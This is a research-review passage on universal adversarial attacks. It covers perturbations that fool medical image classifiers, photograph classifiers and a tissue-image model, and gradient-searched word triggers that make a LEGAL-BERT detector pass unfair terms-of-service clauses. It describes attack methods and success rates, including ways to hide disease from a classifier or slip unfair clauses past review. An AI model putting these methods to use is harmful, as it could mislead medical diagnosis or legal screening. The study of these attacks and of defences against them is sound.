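Hirano and colleagues also tried to make Small more resistant through adversarial training, using perturbations limited by the maximum norm. They first made ten universal perturbations against the model. They then added one of the ten, picked at random, to each image in a random half of the training set, left the other half clean, and trained the model on this mixed set for five more passes. Finally, they made a new perturbation against the retrained model and measured its effect, since a model might learn to resist the ten it was trained on and still be vulnerable to a new one. They repeated the procedure five times.

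The fooling rate of untargeted perturbations at 2% fell from 87.4% to 22.1%. The success rate of 1% perturbations aimed at COVID-19 fell from 84.0% to 16.5%. A rate of 16.5% is close to no effect, because Small had assigned 12.6% of the test images to COVID-19 under a random pattern before retraining. Corrected for that baseline, the gain drops from 0.82 to 0.04. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%.

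Pneumonia, a common class, remained the most vulnerable. The retrained model still misclassified 45% of pneumonia images under the untargeted attack and labeled 15% of them as COVID-19 under the attack aimed at that class. Hirano and colleagues report that it classified almost all normal and COVID-19 images correctly under both attacks.

For the attack aimed at COVID-19, the figures don't quite support this. A success rate of 16.5% means the model assigned 38 of the 231 test images to COVID-19. Fifteen of these were pneumonia images, so at most 23 were real COVID-19 cases, and the model missed at least 8 of the 31. Before retraining, it had missed 4 on clean images. Training a model to resist false signs of COVID-19 may also make it overlook real ones, although a difference of four images is weak evidence.

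Hirano and colleagues didn't report retraining the model against perturbations aimed at the normal class, which an attacker could use to hide an infection. They note that retraining takes a lot of computing and leaves some vulnerability. It may also work less well on other models. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey, describes a pneumonia-detection study in which retraining largely failed to protect against a universal perturbation. Newer medical models are still vulnerable. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a single perturbation made to fool one large model for tissue images also degraded the performance of six others.

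## Skin lesions: seven classes of very different size

The COVID-19 networks were trained on a single, very uneven set of images, so there were no results from balanced data to compare them with. In a 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues attacked classifiers for three kinds of medical image, and only the skin-lesion dataset had uneven classes. They aimed perturbations at moles, the largest class, and at melanoma, which had a sixth as many images. Melanoma was the harder target on some networks and the easier one on others. The hardest class to target in the whole study was in a balanced set of retina scans.

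### The images and the networks

The skin classifiers sort photographs into seven classes:

| Class | Training images | Share | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 4,689 | 67.0% | 2,016 |
| Melanoma | 778 | 11.1% | 335 |
| Benign keratosis | 764 | 10.9% | 335 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 370 | 5.3% | 144 |
| Actinic keratosis | 229 | 3.3% | 98 |
| Vascular lesions | 94 | 1.3% | 48 |
| Dermatofibroma | 76 | 1.1% | 39 |

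The imbalance ratio is 62. By the log-frequency rule, a model trained on these images without correction would start with moles 1.8 points ahead of melanoma and 4.1 points ahead of dermatofibroma, a benign lump. Melanoma is the second-largest class, so an attack targeting it has a much smaller gap to overcome than one targeting dermatofibroma would. Hirano and colleagues reported no attacks targeting the five smaller classes.

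Hirano and colleagues trained the skin classifiers with oversampling. Showing every class equally often would have meant repeating each dermatofibroma image about 62 times for every showing of a mole image. Without a correction, networks recognise rare lesions poorly. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), a network trained in the ordinary way on a larger skin collection recognised 85.9% of moles but only 33.3% of dermatofibromas and 10.5% of vascular lesions, although both rare types look distinctive. A network that Hirano and colleagues had retrained to resist perturbations still recognised about three quarters of the images in each of these two rare classes while under attack, so oversampling seems to have helped.

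The retina scans show cross-sections of the back of the eye. Their four classes are normal, drusen (small deposits), swelling caused by diabetes, and new blood vessels growing where they shouldn't. Each class has 1,960 training images and 840 test images. A set of chest X-rays is also balanced, with 900 training images in each of its two classes, normal and pneumonia.

For each dataset, Hirano and colleagues took seven standard network architectures pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them further on the medical images. They searched for perturbations much as in the COVID-19 study and again set the size limit as a percentage of the average image's norm.

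### Where the untargeted perturbations led

On Inception V3, an untargeted perturbation at 4% of the Euclidean norm changed the predictions for 92.2% of the skin test images. About 53% of the images were then classified as dermatofibroma and 32% as actinic keratosis, although these classes make up only 1.3% and 3.3% of the test set.

Hirano and colleagues suggest that the imbalance may be responsible, by the same arithmetic as in the COVID-19 study. That arithmetic is a good explanation for why the search avoided moles, since sending every training image there would change only 33% of predictions, while sending them all to any one of the other six classes would change between 89% and 99%. But it is a weak explanation for why the search favored dermatofibroma over melanoma, and it doesn't explain why dermatofibroma was favored over vascular lesions, which are almost as rare. Hardly any images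 ended up classified as vascular lesions, and nearly all the real vascular lesions were classified as something else.

Two later studies attacked some of the same networks. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, repeated the attack with perturbations made from the medical training images, for comparison with ones made from everyday photographs. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, assumed an attacker who can't look inside the network and sees only the probabilities it gives each class. The skin images gathered in different classes each time:

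| Study | Network | Main destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues, Euclidean norm | Inception V3 | Actinic keratosis, dermatofibroma |
| Hirano and colleagues, maximum norm | Inception V3 | Basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma |
| Hirano and colleagues, Euclidean norm | VGG16 | Benign keratosis |
| Minagi and colleagues | Inception V3 | Melanoma, benign keratosis |
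| Koga and Takemoto | Inception V3 | Benign keratosis |
| Koga and Takemoto | ResNet50 | Melanoma |
| Koga and Takemoto | VGG16 | Basal cell carcinoma, benign keratosis |

Moles are never the destination class, as expected from the arithmetic. Which other class becomes the destination depends on the network and the details of the search, and the search doesn't reliably find the class that would change the most predictions. On VGG16, the destination was benign keratosis, and the perturbation changed 87.6% of predictions. Sending every test image to that class would change about 89%, while sending them all to dermatofibroma would change 99%.

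Dominant labels also appeared in the balanced data. With the perturbation, Inception V3 classified 95% of the retina scans as new blood vessels, while ResNet50 classified most as diabetic swelling. Giving every scan the same label would have produced a fooling rate of at most 75% whichever of the four classes was used, so the preference must have come from the networks or the search. The chest X-rays had no dominant label on Inception V3, which classified about 80% of normal images as pneumonia and 84% of pneumonia images as normal. This brought the fooling rate to 81.7%, well above the 50% possible if every image had received the same label.

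If the search for a pattern ignores classes, the altered images may not gather in one class. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for a pattern that changes the features of tissue images as much as possible. The networks' probabilities then spread over the wrong classes without a consistent peak in any of them.

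### Melanoma and moles on seven architectures

For the targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues used perturbations of 2% for skin images and 6% for retina scans, measured in the Euclidean norm. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the rate for a random pattern in brackets, followed by the corrected gain.

| Architecture | Melanoma | Moles | New blood vessels | Normal retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
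| Inception V3 | 94.4 (12.2), 0.94 | 93.3 (65.6), 0.81 | 95.9 (24.8), 0.95 | 84.1 (25.7), 0.79 |
| VGG16 | 40.4 (8.3), 0.35 | 89.6 (71.7), 0.63 | 97.7 (24.9), 0.97 | 32.4 (25.4), 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 64.6 (8.7), 0.61 | 91.6 (72.1), 0.70 | 97.5 (24.9), 0.97 | 41.2 (25.9), 0.21 |
| ResNet50 | 92.4 (11.8), 0.91 | 97.9 (66.5), 0.94 | 98.5 (24.5), 0.98 | 84.9 (25.8), 0.80 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.3 (16.1), 0.97 | 92.4 (61.0), 0.81 | 96.2 (24.7), 0.95 | 84.5 (25.6), 0.79 |
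| DenseNet 121 | 90.5 (13.4), 0.89 | 92.1 (65.2), 0.77 | 88.1 (24.7), 0.84 | 41.8 (25.3), 0.22 |
| DenseNet 169 | 92.9 (12.2), 0.92 | 92.9 (65.8), 0.79 | 92.7 (24.2), 0.90 | 41.7 (25.0), 0.22 |

Melanoma was an easier target than moles on four architectures, slightly harder on ResNet50, and clearly harder on VGG16 and VGG19. The average gain over all seven architectures is 0.80 for melanoma and 0.78 for moles.

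On Inception V3, the two raw success rates are almost equal, but the results for each true class differ. The perturbation aimed at melanoma moved 94% of moles into the melanoma class, while the one aimed at moles moved only 77% of melanomas into the mole class. If this network were still biased toward predicting moles, the second figure should have been higher.

VGG16 and VGG19 may have kept some of that head start for moles despite the oversampling. With a random pattern added, they classified 8% to 9% of the test images as melanoma (true share 11%) and 72% as moles (true share 67%). Inception ResNet V2, which classified the most images as melanoma under a random pattern, was also the easiest to push towards melanoma. But a remaining head start should make moles an especially easy target on the VGG networks, and these had the lowest gains for moles as well. Hirano and colleagues describe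 both VGG networks as relatively robust and connect this with earlier findings that shallower networks resist attacks better. General resistance combined with a slight bias towards moles would fit the figures, but this is a guess, since there are only seven architectures and two of them are closely related.

The difficulty disappears with a larger perturbation. When Minagi and colleagues raised its size from 2% to 4%, the attack on VGG16 succeeded 97.6% of the time when targeting melanoma and 98.7% when targeting moles, which corresponds to gains of 0.97 and 0.95.

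### A hard target in balanced data

The VGG16 result alone isn't enough to show that rarer classes are harder to reach, because the retina scans had a large gap between classes with exactly the same number of training images. On both VGG networks and both DenseNets, the attack reached the normal class only 32% to 42% of the time, when about 25% of the images would have landed there anyway. On the same four networks, the class of new blood vessels had gains between 0.84 and 0.97. This gap is much wider than any between melanoma and moles.

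The choice of architecture alone can't explain it either, since the DenseNets were easy to push towards melanoma. Perhaps a fixed pattern can imitate a sign of disease more easily than it can hide one, because the signs are in different places in different eyes. The chest X-rays are evidence against this, since they were no harder to push towards normal than towards pneumonia, with success rates between 92% and 98% for both classes on all seven architectures.

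A larger perturbation removed this obstacle too. With a perturbation of 8% under the maximum norm, Minagi and colleagues got all three networks they tried, including VGG16, to classify images as normal retina at least 98% of the time. They changed both the norm and the size, so the two effects can't be separated.

The attack by Koga and Takemoto gives a similar comparison between uneven and balanced classes. Their search tries small random changes and keeps a change only if it raises the total probability that the network gives the target class over a set of sample images. With perturbations of 4% on skin and 8% on retina scans, it had these results:

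| Network | Melanoma | Moles | New blood vessels | Normal retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 60.9 (10.4), 0.56 | 63.8 (64.8), −0.03 | 92.2 (25.2), 0.90 | 27.3 (27.2), 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 81.2 (10.6), 0.79 | 76.0 (66.6), 0.28 | 93.5 (24.8), 0.91 | 28.6 (28.3), 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 79.0 (7.7), 0.77 | 80.0 (72.4), 0.28 | 97.9 (24.6), 0.97 | 25.1 (26.5), −0.02 |

Here the common class, moles, was the harder target on every network. Koga and Takemoto suggest this may be because moles were so abundant. Most sample images already had a high probability of being moles, so the search seldom found a change that raised the total probability. They also point out that an attacker who sees only the outputs has less information. Abundance can't explain the failure on normal retinas, since that search used 200 images from each of the four classes. Something other than abundance may therefore have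 made moles hard to target too.

### Retraining on uneven and balanced classes

Hirano and colleagues then retrained Inception V3 on universal perturbations, using the same five-round procedure as in the COVID-19 study. Accuracy on clean images didn't suffer on any of the three datasets, but resistance to new perturbations differed greatly:

| Dataset | Classes | Untargeted fooling rate | Targeted success rate | Baseline |
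|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 7, uneven | 92.2% to 82.1% | 95% to 30% (melanoma) | 10% |
| Retina | 4, equal | 70.2% to 13.1% | 95% to 25% (new blood vessels) | 25% |
| Chest | 2, equal | 81.7% to 46.7% | 95% to 50% (pneumonia) | 50% |

Retraining also largely failed on the chest X-rays, even though their classes are balanced. This complicates the comparison between skin and retina, which on its own would suggest that uneven classes make retraining less effective. Before retraining, the perturbation swapped the two chest X-ray classes. Afterwards, it pushed almost all images into one class, with 96% classified as normal. That can change at most half the predictions in a balanced set, so the fooling rate fell by 35 percentage points even though the network remained vulnerable.

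Most of the small improvement on skin images also reflects a change in the class to which the perturbed images were assigned. This was mainly actinic keratosis after the third round, benign keratosis after the fourth, and melanoma after the fifth, when about 92% of the perturbed images were classified as melanoma. An attack that pushes every image to melanoma has a fooling rate of at most 89%. Each round may have blocked the attack toward one class and left the others open. On the retina scans, the main remaining weakness was that 40% of normal scans were classified as diabetic swelling.

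In the COVID-19 study, the fourth case, retraining greatly reduced the fooling rate even though the classes were very uneven. Of the four datasets, two uneven and two balanced, retraining against untargeted perturbations worked on one of each kind and mostly failed on the other two.

Perturbation size fits these results better, since retraining worked where the perturbations were small. Sizes given as percentages of the average norm hide large differences, because the retina scans are much darker than the other images. If each grey pixel counts as one value and the untargeted perturbations are spread evenly over all pixels and colour channels, they come to about 6.6 brightness levels out of 255 on skin images, 5.5 on chest X-rays and 3.0 on retina scans. In the COVID-19 study, no pixel could change by more than about 4.7 levels.

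For the targeted attacks, the sizes were much closer, at 3.3 levels on skin, 3.0 on retina scans and 2.7 on chest X-rays. The skin classifier does stand out here, because its success rate stayed at about 30%, a gain of roughly 0.2, while the rates on both balanced datasets returned to their baselines.

A shortage of examples in the rare classes doesn't explain the errors that remained after retraining. In each round, each perturbation appeared on only about four dermatofibromas but on more than 200 moles. Yet the retrained network classified 30% of the perturbed moles as melanoma, compared with 12% of the dermatofibromas. The rate was about 20% for both benign keratosis and vascular lesions, and 1% for basal cell carcinoma. Moles and melanomas can look very alike, which may matter more here than the number of examples.

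### Other differences between the datasets

The skin images are also harder to classify. Inception V3 had an accuracy of 87.7% on them, compared with 95.5% on retina scans and 97.6% on chest X-rays. In the untargeted experiments, a random pattern changed 14.1% of its predictions on skin images, 1.0% on retina scans and 2.4% on chest X-rays. More of the skin images probably lie close to a boundary between classes, where a smaller perturbation can change the prediction.

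An untargeted perturbation made on Inception V3 changed about 45% of skin predictions on the other architectures, compared with 2% for retina scans and 10% for chest X-rays. Hirano and colleagues suggest that perturbations may transfer more easily when images are in colour and there are more classes. Uneven class sizes could also contribute, since the skin set differs from the others in all three respects.

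Training on two versions of the skin data could isolate the effect of imbalance. One would contain 76 images from each class, or 532 in total, and the other would contain 532 images in the original proportions. Colour, number of classes and amount of data would be the same in both. Both classifiers would be weaker than the one in the study, which was trained on more images.

More recent work on uneven datasets rarely allows such a comparison. *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper on attacks that alter each medical image separately, compares methods by overall success rates on a skin test set in which 60% of the images are moles. A method that did well only on moles could still score highly.

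*AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (2026) reports results by class for an attack that places a visible patch on photographs of cassava plants. The attack's success rate was lowest, at 14%, for the largest class, which had 61% of the images. It ranged from 48% to 90% for the other four classes, but didn't consistently rise as classes got smaller. It was 59% for the rarest disease, with 5% of the images, and 90% for healthy plants, with 12%.

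These success rates also equal 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so they may include images that the model misclassified without a patch. If so, the patch reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on the rarest disease, 10 on the most common and 53 on healthy plants. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *TAET* that a class with many training images can be among the weakest under attack. Their defence therefore chooses which classes to strengthen based on the model's loss on each class instead of the number of images.

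## Universal perturbations made from balanced or unrelated images

In the medical studies, some classes were much easier to target than others, but the cause was unclear. Rarity need not be the reason, because classes may differ in this way even when the training data are balanced. An uneven optimisation set could also distort the search for a perturbation, whatever the model has learned. Researchers have tested both possibilities with balanced photograph collections and with perturbations made from images unrelated to the attacked model's task. Most of these experiments come from one group at KAIST, a South Korean university, so they are not independent of one another.

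### Unequal effects on equal classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* reports an attack on a network trained on this dataset. Adding one untargeted perturbation to every test image, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 6.6%, but some classes kept a high accuracy.

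The birds probably kept their label because the perturbation pushed predictions towards "bird". If it had made the model label every image "bird", accuracy would have been 10%, since only the birds would have been classified correctly. A class can therefore look resistant simply because the perturbation pushes other images towards it.

The researchers next made a separate perturbation for each class, using only images of that class. Accuracy then fell to about 10% or less in all ten classes, including birds. These perturbations are of little practical use to an attacker, who would have to know an input's true class to choose the right one, but they are useful for adversarial training. Under a new universal attack, a network trained on class-specific perturbations had an accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 88.5% for a network trained on one shared perturbation at a time. Accuracy on clean images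 was almost the same for both.

After training on the shared perturbation, "bird" was among the weakest classes, along with "cat", "deer" and "dog", so its resistance in the original network can't have been a fixed property of bird pictures. Some weaknesses are more stable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that cats were especially vulnerable to perturbations made for individual images, again with balanced data, and that different architectures had much the same strong and weak classes. They suspect that a class is weak when another class has very similar features, as cats and dogs do.

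Classes of similar size can also differ in how easily they are targeted. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, gives success rates for eight target classes in ImageNet, where classes are almost equal in size. On AlexNet, the rates ranged from 30.1% for hand-held computers to 72.3% for figs. With 1,000 classes, the baseline is only about 0.1%, so it can't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the rates for another eight targets ranged from 44% to 78% on one network.

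The order of the targets by difficulty also varied between networks. Of the eight ImageNet targets, "combination lock" was the hardest on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152 but the second easiest on GoogLeNet. A gap of 40 percentage points between two targets can arise without any class imbalance. In Hirano and colleagues' skin study, the gaps in corrected gain between melanoma and moles were below 40 points on every architecture. The largest gap between COVID-19 and a common class was wider, at 0.69.

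### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who first noticed dominant labels, suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, a perturbation in almost any direction would be likely to move images into those regions.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this idea on VGG16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). Their untargeted perturbation changed 97.4% of the predictions on ImageNet test images, and the network classified 90.1% of the images as brain coral. With random noise that changed 42.7% of predictions, the network classified only 50 of the 50,000 images (0.1%) as brain coral. Random noise should have produced that label often if brain coral occupied such a large region.

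They also searched for perturbations using images from a single class. These fooled the network nearly as often as perturbations made from all classes, but the dominant label changed with the chosen class. The network's regions don't change with the images used in the search, so their size can't be the main reason why one label dominates. This argument assumes that a label's share of the perturbed images should be proportional to the size of its region, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hadn't claimed. Random noise may also miss directions that an optimised perturbation can find.

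The group's explanation is that a universal perturbation contains strong features of one class, and that the photographs act like noise beside it. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), they fed a network a photograph alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together. They measured how closely the class scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

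In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph of a lorikeet. The perturbation is barely visible to a person, but it determined almost all of the network's response. The scores for the combined image had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the perturbation alone and 0.06 with those for the photograph alone. When ordinary random noise replaced the perturbation, the correlations were 0.21 with the noise and 0.97 with the photograph.

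Untargeted perturbations behave similarly, but the effect is weaker. On VGG16, the class scores for the perturbation alone closely matched the average scores for the perturbed images. The dominant label in effect becomes the target of the search, although none was specified.

Some photographs resist universal perturbations. A photograph of a pineapple kept its label under the perturbation aimed at "sea lion", and the network's scores for the combined image stayed close to those for the photograph alone. The same images tend to resist different perturbations. Zhang and colleagues made several untargeted perturbations for the same network and found that 1,282 of 50,000 images kept their prediction under one and 1,307 under another. The two groups shared 1,028 images, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The resistant images tended to have strong edges or repeated patterns. A class with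 many such images could be hard to attack for reasons unrelated to its size.

This explains why so many images end up with the same label, but it doesn't predict which label the search will find. Class sizes could still influence that. Random noise hardly ever produced the label brain coral, whereas the COVID-19 networks tended to predict their dominant label under random patterns alone.

### Searching on unrelated photographs

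If photographs are only a background for the perturbation, an attacker should be able to use almost any varied set of them. The 2020 experiments tested this with targeted perturbations against five ImageNet networks. Each search used either the original ImageNet training images or images from COCO, Pascal VOC, or Places365. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday objects, and Places365 shows scenes.

Averaged over the eight target classes, success rates with COCO were within 3 percentage points of those with ImageNet on every network. Places365 did worse on some networks, with a gap of 7 points on VGG19. Almost all of that gap came from the target "fig", for which perturbations succeeded 74.4% of the time when made from ImageNet images and 24.3% when made from Places365. Without "fig", the average gap was about 1 point. The Places365 perturbation for "fig" still changed 93% to 94% of predictions,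 but mostly to other classes.

The images do need some variety. With plain white images or random noise, success rates were below 1%. The network classified the perturbation made on white images as a sea lion when it saw the perturbation alone, but the effect disappeared once a photograph was added. The number of images matters too, especially when they are unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues report these success rates on VGG16:

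| Images in the search | From ImageNet | From Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

Perturbations for untargeted attacks can be made from artificial images instead of photographs. Zhang and colleagues used jigsaw patterns, and their perturbations changed 84% of predictions on average across five networks. The original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which used real training images, averaged 82%.

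The attacker doesn't need examples of the target class, as with the text triggers that Singla and colleagues made without real reviews. A shortage of examples therefore wouldn't prevent a search aimed at a rare class, but whether the search succeeded would depend on what the classifier has learned.

### Everyday photographs against medical networks

Minagi and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They attacked Hirano and colleagues' networks for skin lesions, retina scans and chest X-rays using 100,000 photographs drawn at random from either ImageNet or Open Images, another large collection. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may still have responded to features of everyday photographs.

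At the same sizes, perturbations made from the medical training images succeeded at least 97% of the time for every target. The table gives the success rates in per cent for perturbations made from ImageNet photographs, with the rate for a random pattern in brackets, followed by the corrected gain.

| Target | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 97.1 (14.5), 0.97 | 96.0 (11.8), 0.95 | 10.5 (8.8), 0.02 |
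| Moles | 98.8 (64.1), 0.97 | 96.2 (70.2), 0.87 | 86.6 (73.3), 0.50 |
| New blood vessels | 99.2 (26.5), 0.99 | 35.5 (26.1), 0.13 | 98.3 (25.4), 0.98 |
| Normal retina | 98.2 (27.6), 0.98 | 99.7 (29.3), 1.00 | 92.3 (26.5), 0.90 |
| Normal chest | 97.6 (55.7), 0.95 | 100 (54.4), 1.00 | 95.7 (54.8), 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 60.0 (45.0), 0.27 | 75.3 (46.1), 0.54 | 72.3 (44.1), 0.50 |

Most of the attacks worked about as well as those made from medical images. The clearest failure was melanoma on VGG16, where the success rate stayed near the random level with both photograph collections. The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but this appears to be a mistake, because the same sentence lists ResNet50 among the networks with success rates of about 95%, which matches the table.

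Pneumonia was a harder target than the normal class on all three chest networks, even though they were trained on equal numbers of images from both classes. Minagi and colleagues attribute this to the networks classifying about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia before any attack. Most images in a search aimed at pneumonia were therefore already in the target class, so the search seldom changed the perturbation. Koga and Takemoto had suggested much the same reason for their difficulty targeting moles.

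The untargeted attacks on chest X-rays also fit this explanation. Perturbations made from photographs pushed most X-rays into the normal class, which was the less common label in the optimisation set. This limited the fooling rate to about 50%, whereas a perturbation made from the balanced medical images had made Inception V3 swap the two classes.

The explanation works less well for the retina scans. Minagi and colleagues say that the normal class was the abundant label there and that attacks on it were less effective, but these attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time on all three networks. The attack that failed was the one on new blood vessels with ResNet50. They give no specific reason for the melanoma failure. The attack made from medical images had worked on VGG16 at the same size, so the choice of optimisation set decided the outcome there.

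A skewed optimisation set can therefore affect the result, but it probably does not make rare targets harder to reach. It leaves the search few images to change when the target label is abundant, and it makes untargeted perturbations favour scarce labels. The skew is a plausible cause of the pull towards COVID-19, but it is a poor explanation for any resistance of a rare target. The relevant labels are those the victim's network assigns to the images, and these can be very uneven even when an attacker picks photographs at random.

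The effect may also depend on the search method. Minagi and colleagues' search doesn't update the perturbation when an image is already in the target class. The 2020 proxy experiments used a loss that keeps driving updates until the target's score is 10 points ahead of the next class, so having many images with the target label would probably hinder that search less.

### When the attacker wants to spare some classes

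The mix of source classes matters most when the attacker wants opposite results for different groups. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, looked for a perturbation that would cause errors in five of CIFAR-100's classes while leaving the other 95 alone. They call such a perturbation class-discriminative. They varied how many images from each group the search used:

| Images in the search | Accuracy lost, five attacked classes | Accuracy lost, other 95 classes |
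|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 1 to 19 | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Natural mix, attacked classes weighted 19 times | 48.2 points | 19.4 points |
| Half from each group | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Attacked classes only | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |

With the natural mix, the search mostly preserved the predictions for the 95 classes and did little to advance the attack. Weighting the attacked classes or sampling them more often corrected this, much as rebalanced training does for a classifier.

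In the last row, the search used only images from the five attacked classes. The perturbation reduced accuracy to 2% in those classes and to 17% in the 95 classes left out of the search. Leaving out a source class therefore makes the attack somewhat weaker for an attacker who wants errors everywhere, but most of the effect carries over. This limits how much averaging over uneven sources can weaken an untargeted attack.

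### Fitting to one image, one class or all of them

A perturbation fitted to a narrow set of images may overfit to details that new images lack. Wang and colleagues' pathology study compared perturbations at three degrees of generality on a network that distinguishes nine types of colorectal tissue with 97.37% accuracy on clean images. The study's new images came from patients with no images in the training set.

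| Perturbation | Accuracy on images used in the search | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One for each tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The perturbations for single images were useless on new ones. Those fitted to a tissue type carried over to a large extent but lost much of their strength. The universal perturbation worked about equally well on new images and on those used in the search, but it was weaker than the others on the latter, so there is a trade-off between generality and strength. It left accuracy close to 11%, which is what guessing among nine equal classes would give. A class-specific perturbation can push accuracy lower because it only has to move images out of one class and into any other.

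However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because the universal search worked on the network's features while the class-specific search increased the classifier's loss on the correct label. When Wang and colleagues made a universal perturbation using a similar loss, it was less effective, so the choice of loss may explain part of the gap on new images.

They also report that the class-specific perturbations had little effect on other tissue types. In *CD-UAP*, by contrast, perturbations fitted to five classes severely affected the other classes, and the class-wise training paper describes its class-specific perturbations as very effective against other classes. The tissue networks may separate their classes differently, or the difference may come from the attack settings.

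If narrow perturbations do overfit, one made from only a few images of a rare source class could look much stronger in the attacker's own tests than it would be on new inputs. In *CD-UAP*, reducing the ImageNet search to 100 images per class, less than a tenth of the training set, lowered the accuracy loss on aircraft from 65 to 52 percentage points.

But an attack made from few images can still be strong. The universal perturbation for tissue images was made from only 900 images, 100 of each type, and using 100,000 made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues used 32 ImageNet images for an untargeted attack on VGG16, rotating, cropping and flipping them to add variety. The resulting perturbation changed 93.5% of predictions, compared with 97.4% for one made from the full training set. An attacker short of images from a rare class could also add images from other classes and use a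 universal perturbation instead.

Wang and colleagues didn't vary the size of any class, so we can't tell from their results whether rare tissue types are harder to attack. Smooth muscle was less affected than the other types across the networks, although the search used as many images of it as of any other type. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its even texture, which fine noise disrupts less.

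## Contract clauses: word triggers against a detector of unfair terms

In both medical studies with uneven classes, the networks' training had counteracted the imbalance. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) describes no such correction for the text classifier it attacks, which sorts clauses from websites' terms of service (ToS) into fair and unfair. About nine in ten clauses are fair. The triggers moved fair clauses into the rare unfair class about as easily as they moved unfair clauses into the common fair class.

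### The clauses and the detector

The dataset contains 20,417 clauses from the terms of 100 online platforms. Legal experts labelled a clause unfair if it tilts the contract too far against the user. Xu and colleagues kept all clauses from one contract in the same part of the data, so that the detector couldn't benefit from having seen similar wording:

| Part | Clauses | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,354 | 10.5% |
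| Development | 8,279 | 10.9% |
| Test | 3,784 | 10.7% |

The detector is LEGAL-BERT, a language model pretrained on legal text and then trained further on these clauses. Its F1 score was 97.7% on fair clauses and 80.1% on unfair ones. F1 combines the share of a class the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

Xu and colleagues give these two F1 scores as the detector's accuracy on each class before the attack. Accuracy within a class differs from F1, but only slightly here. If the F1 scores come from the test set, the class sizes imply that the detector recognised about 98% of fair clauses and 78% of unfair ones.

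### How the search works

The search method comes from Wallace and colleagues and requires access to the model's internals. It starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the" repeated several times, and adds it to each input in a batch. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, so the search can calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the loss for the target class. From this it estimates which tokens would lower the loss most at each position. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best combinations and repeats this on further batches.

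Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on the development set and measured their effect on the test set. Each attack used clauses from only one true class, so the averaging over source classes described earlier does not affect the results. The two attack directions did have different amounts of data for the search, since the development set contains about 900 unfair clauses and about 7,400 fair ones.

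### From unfair to fair

The main experiment simulates a company trying to get an unfair clause past the detector. The table shows the detector's accuracy on unfair clauses, in per cent, after Xu and colleagues inserted a trigger. The first figure is for triggers made from any tokens, and the one in brackets is for triggers made without word fragments or the model's special markers.

| Trigger length | Beginning of clause | Middle | End |
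|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 56.7 (58.4) | 59.9 (60.8) | 60.2 (62.9) |
| 5 tokens | 31.4 (37.1) | 43.6 (46.6) | 43.1 (48.1) |
| 8 tokens | 12.8 (13.9) | 16.9 (19.7) | 19.2 (22.6) |

Trigger length had the largest effect. Eight tokens in the middle of the clause cut accuracy from 80.1% to 16.9%, while three tokens in the same place cut it to 59.9%. Triggers worked best at the beginning of the clause. Leaving out fragments and markers weakened the attack by 1 to 6 percentage points but made the triggers harder for people to notice. When 19 volunteers had to pick the altered sentence out of four, the unrestricted triggers were 21% easier to identify on average.

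### From fair to unfair

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report the opposite attack, which makes the detector label fair clauses as unfair. Because they had limited computing power, they tested the trigger only at the beginning of the clause. The table compares this attack with the matching attacks from unfair to fair. With two classes and one source class, the corrected gain is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes.

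| Trigger length | Accuracy on fair clauses | Gain towards unfair | Accuracy on unfair clauses | Gain towards fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | – | 80.1% | – |
| 3 tokens | 69.8% | 0.29 | 58.4% | 0.27 |
| 5 tokens | 47.6% | 0.51 | 37.1% | 0.54 |
| 8 tokens | 9.0% | 0.91 | 13.9% | 0.83 |

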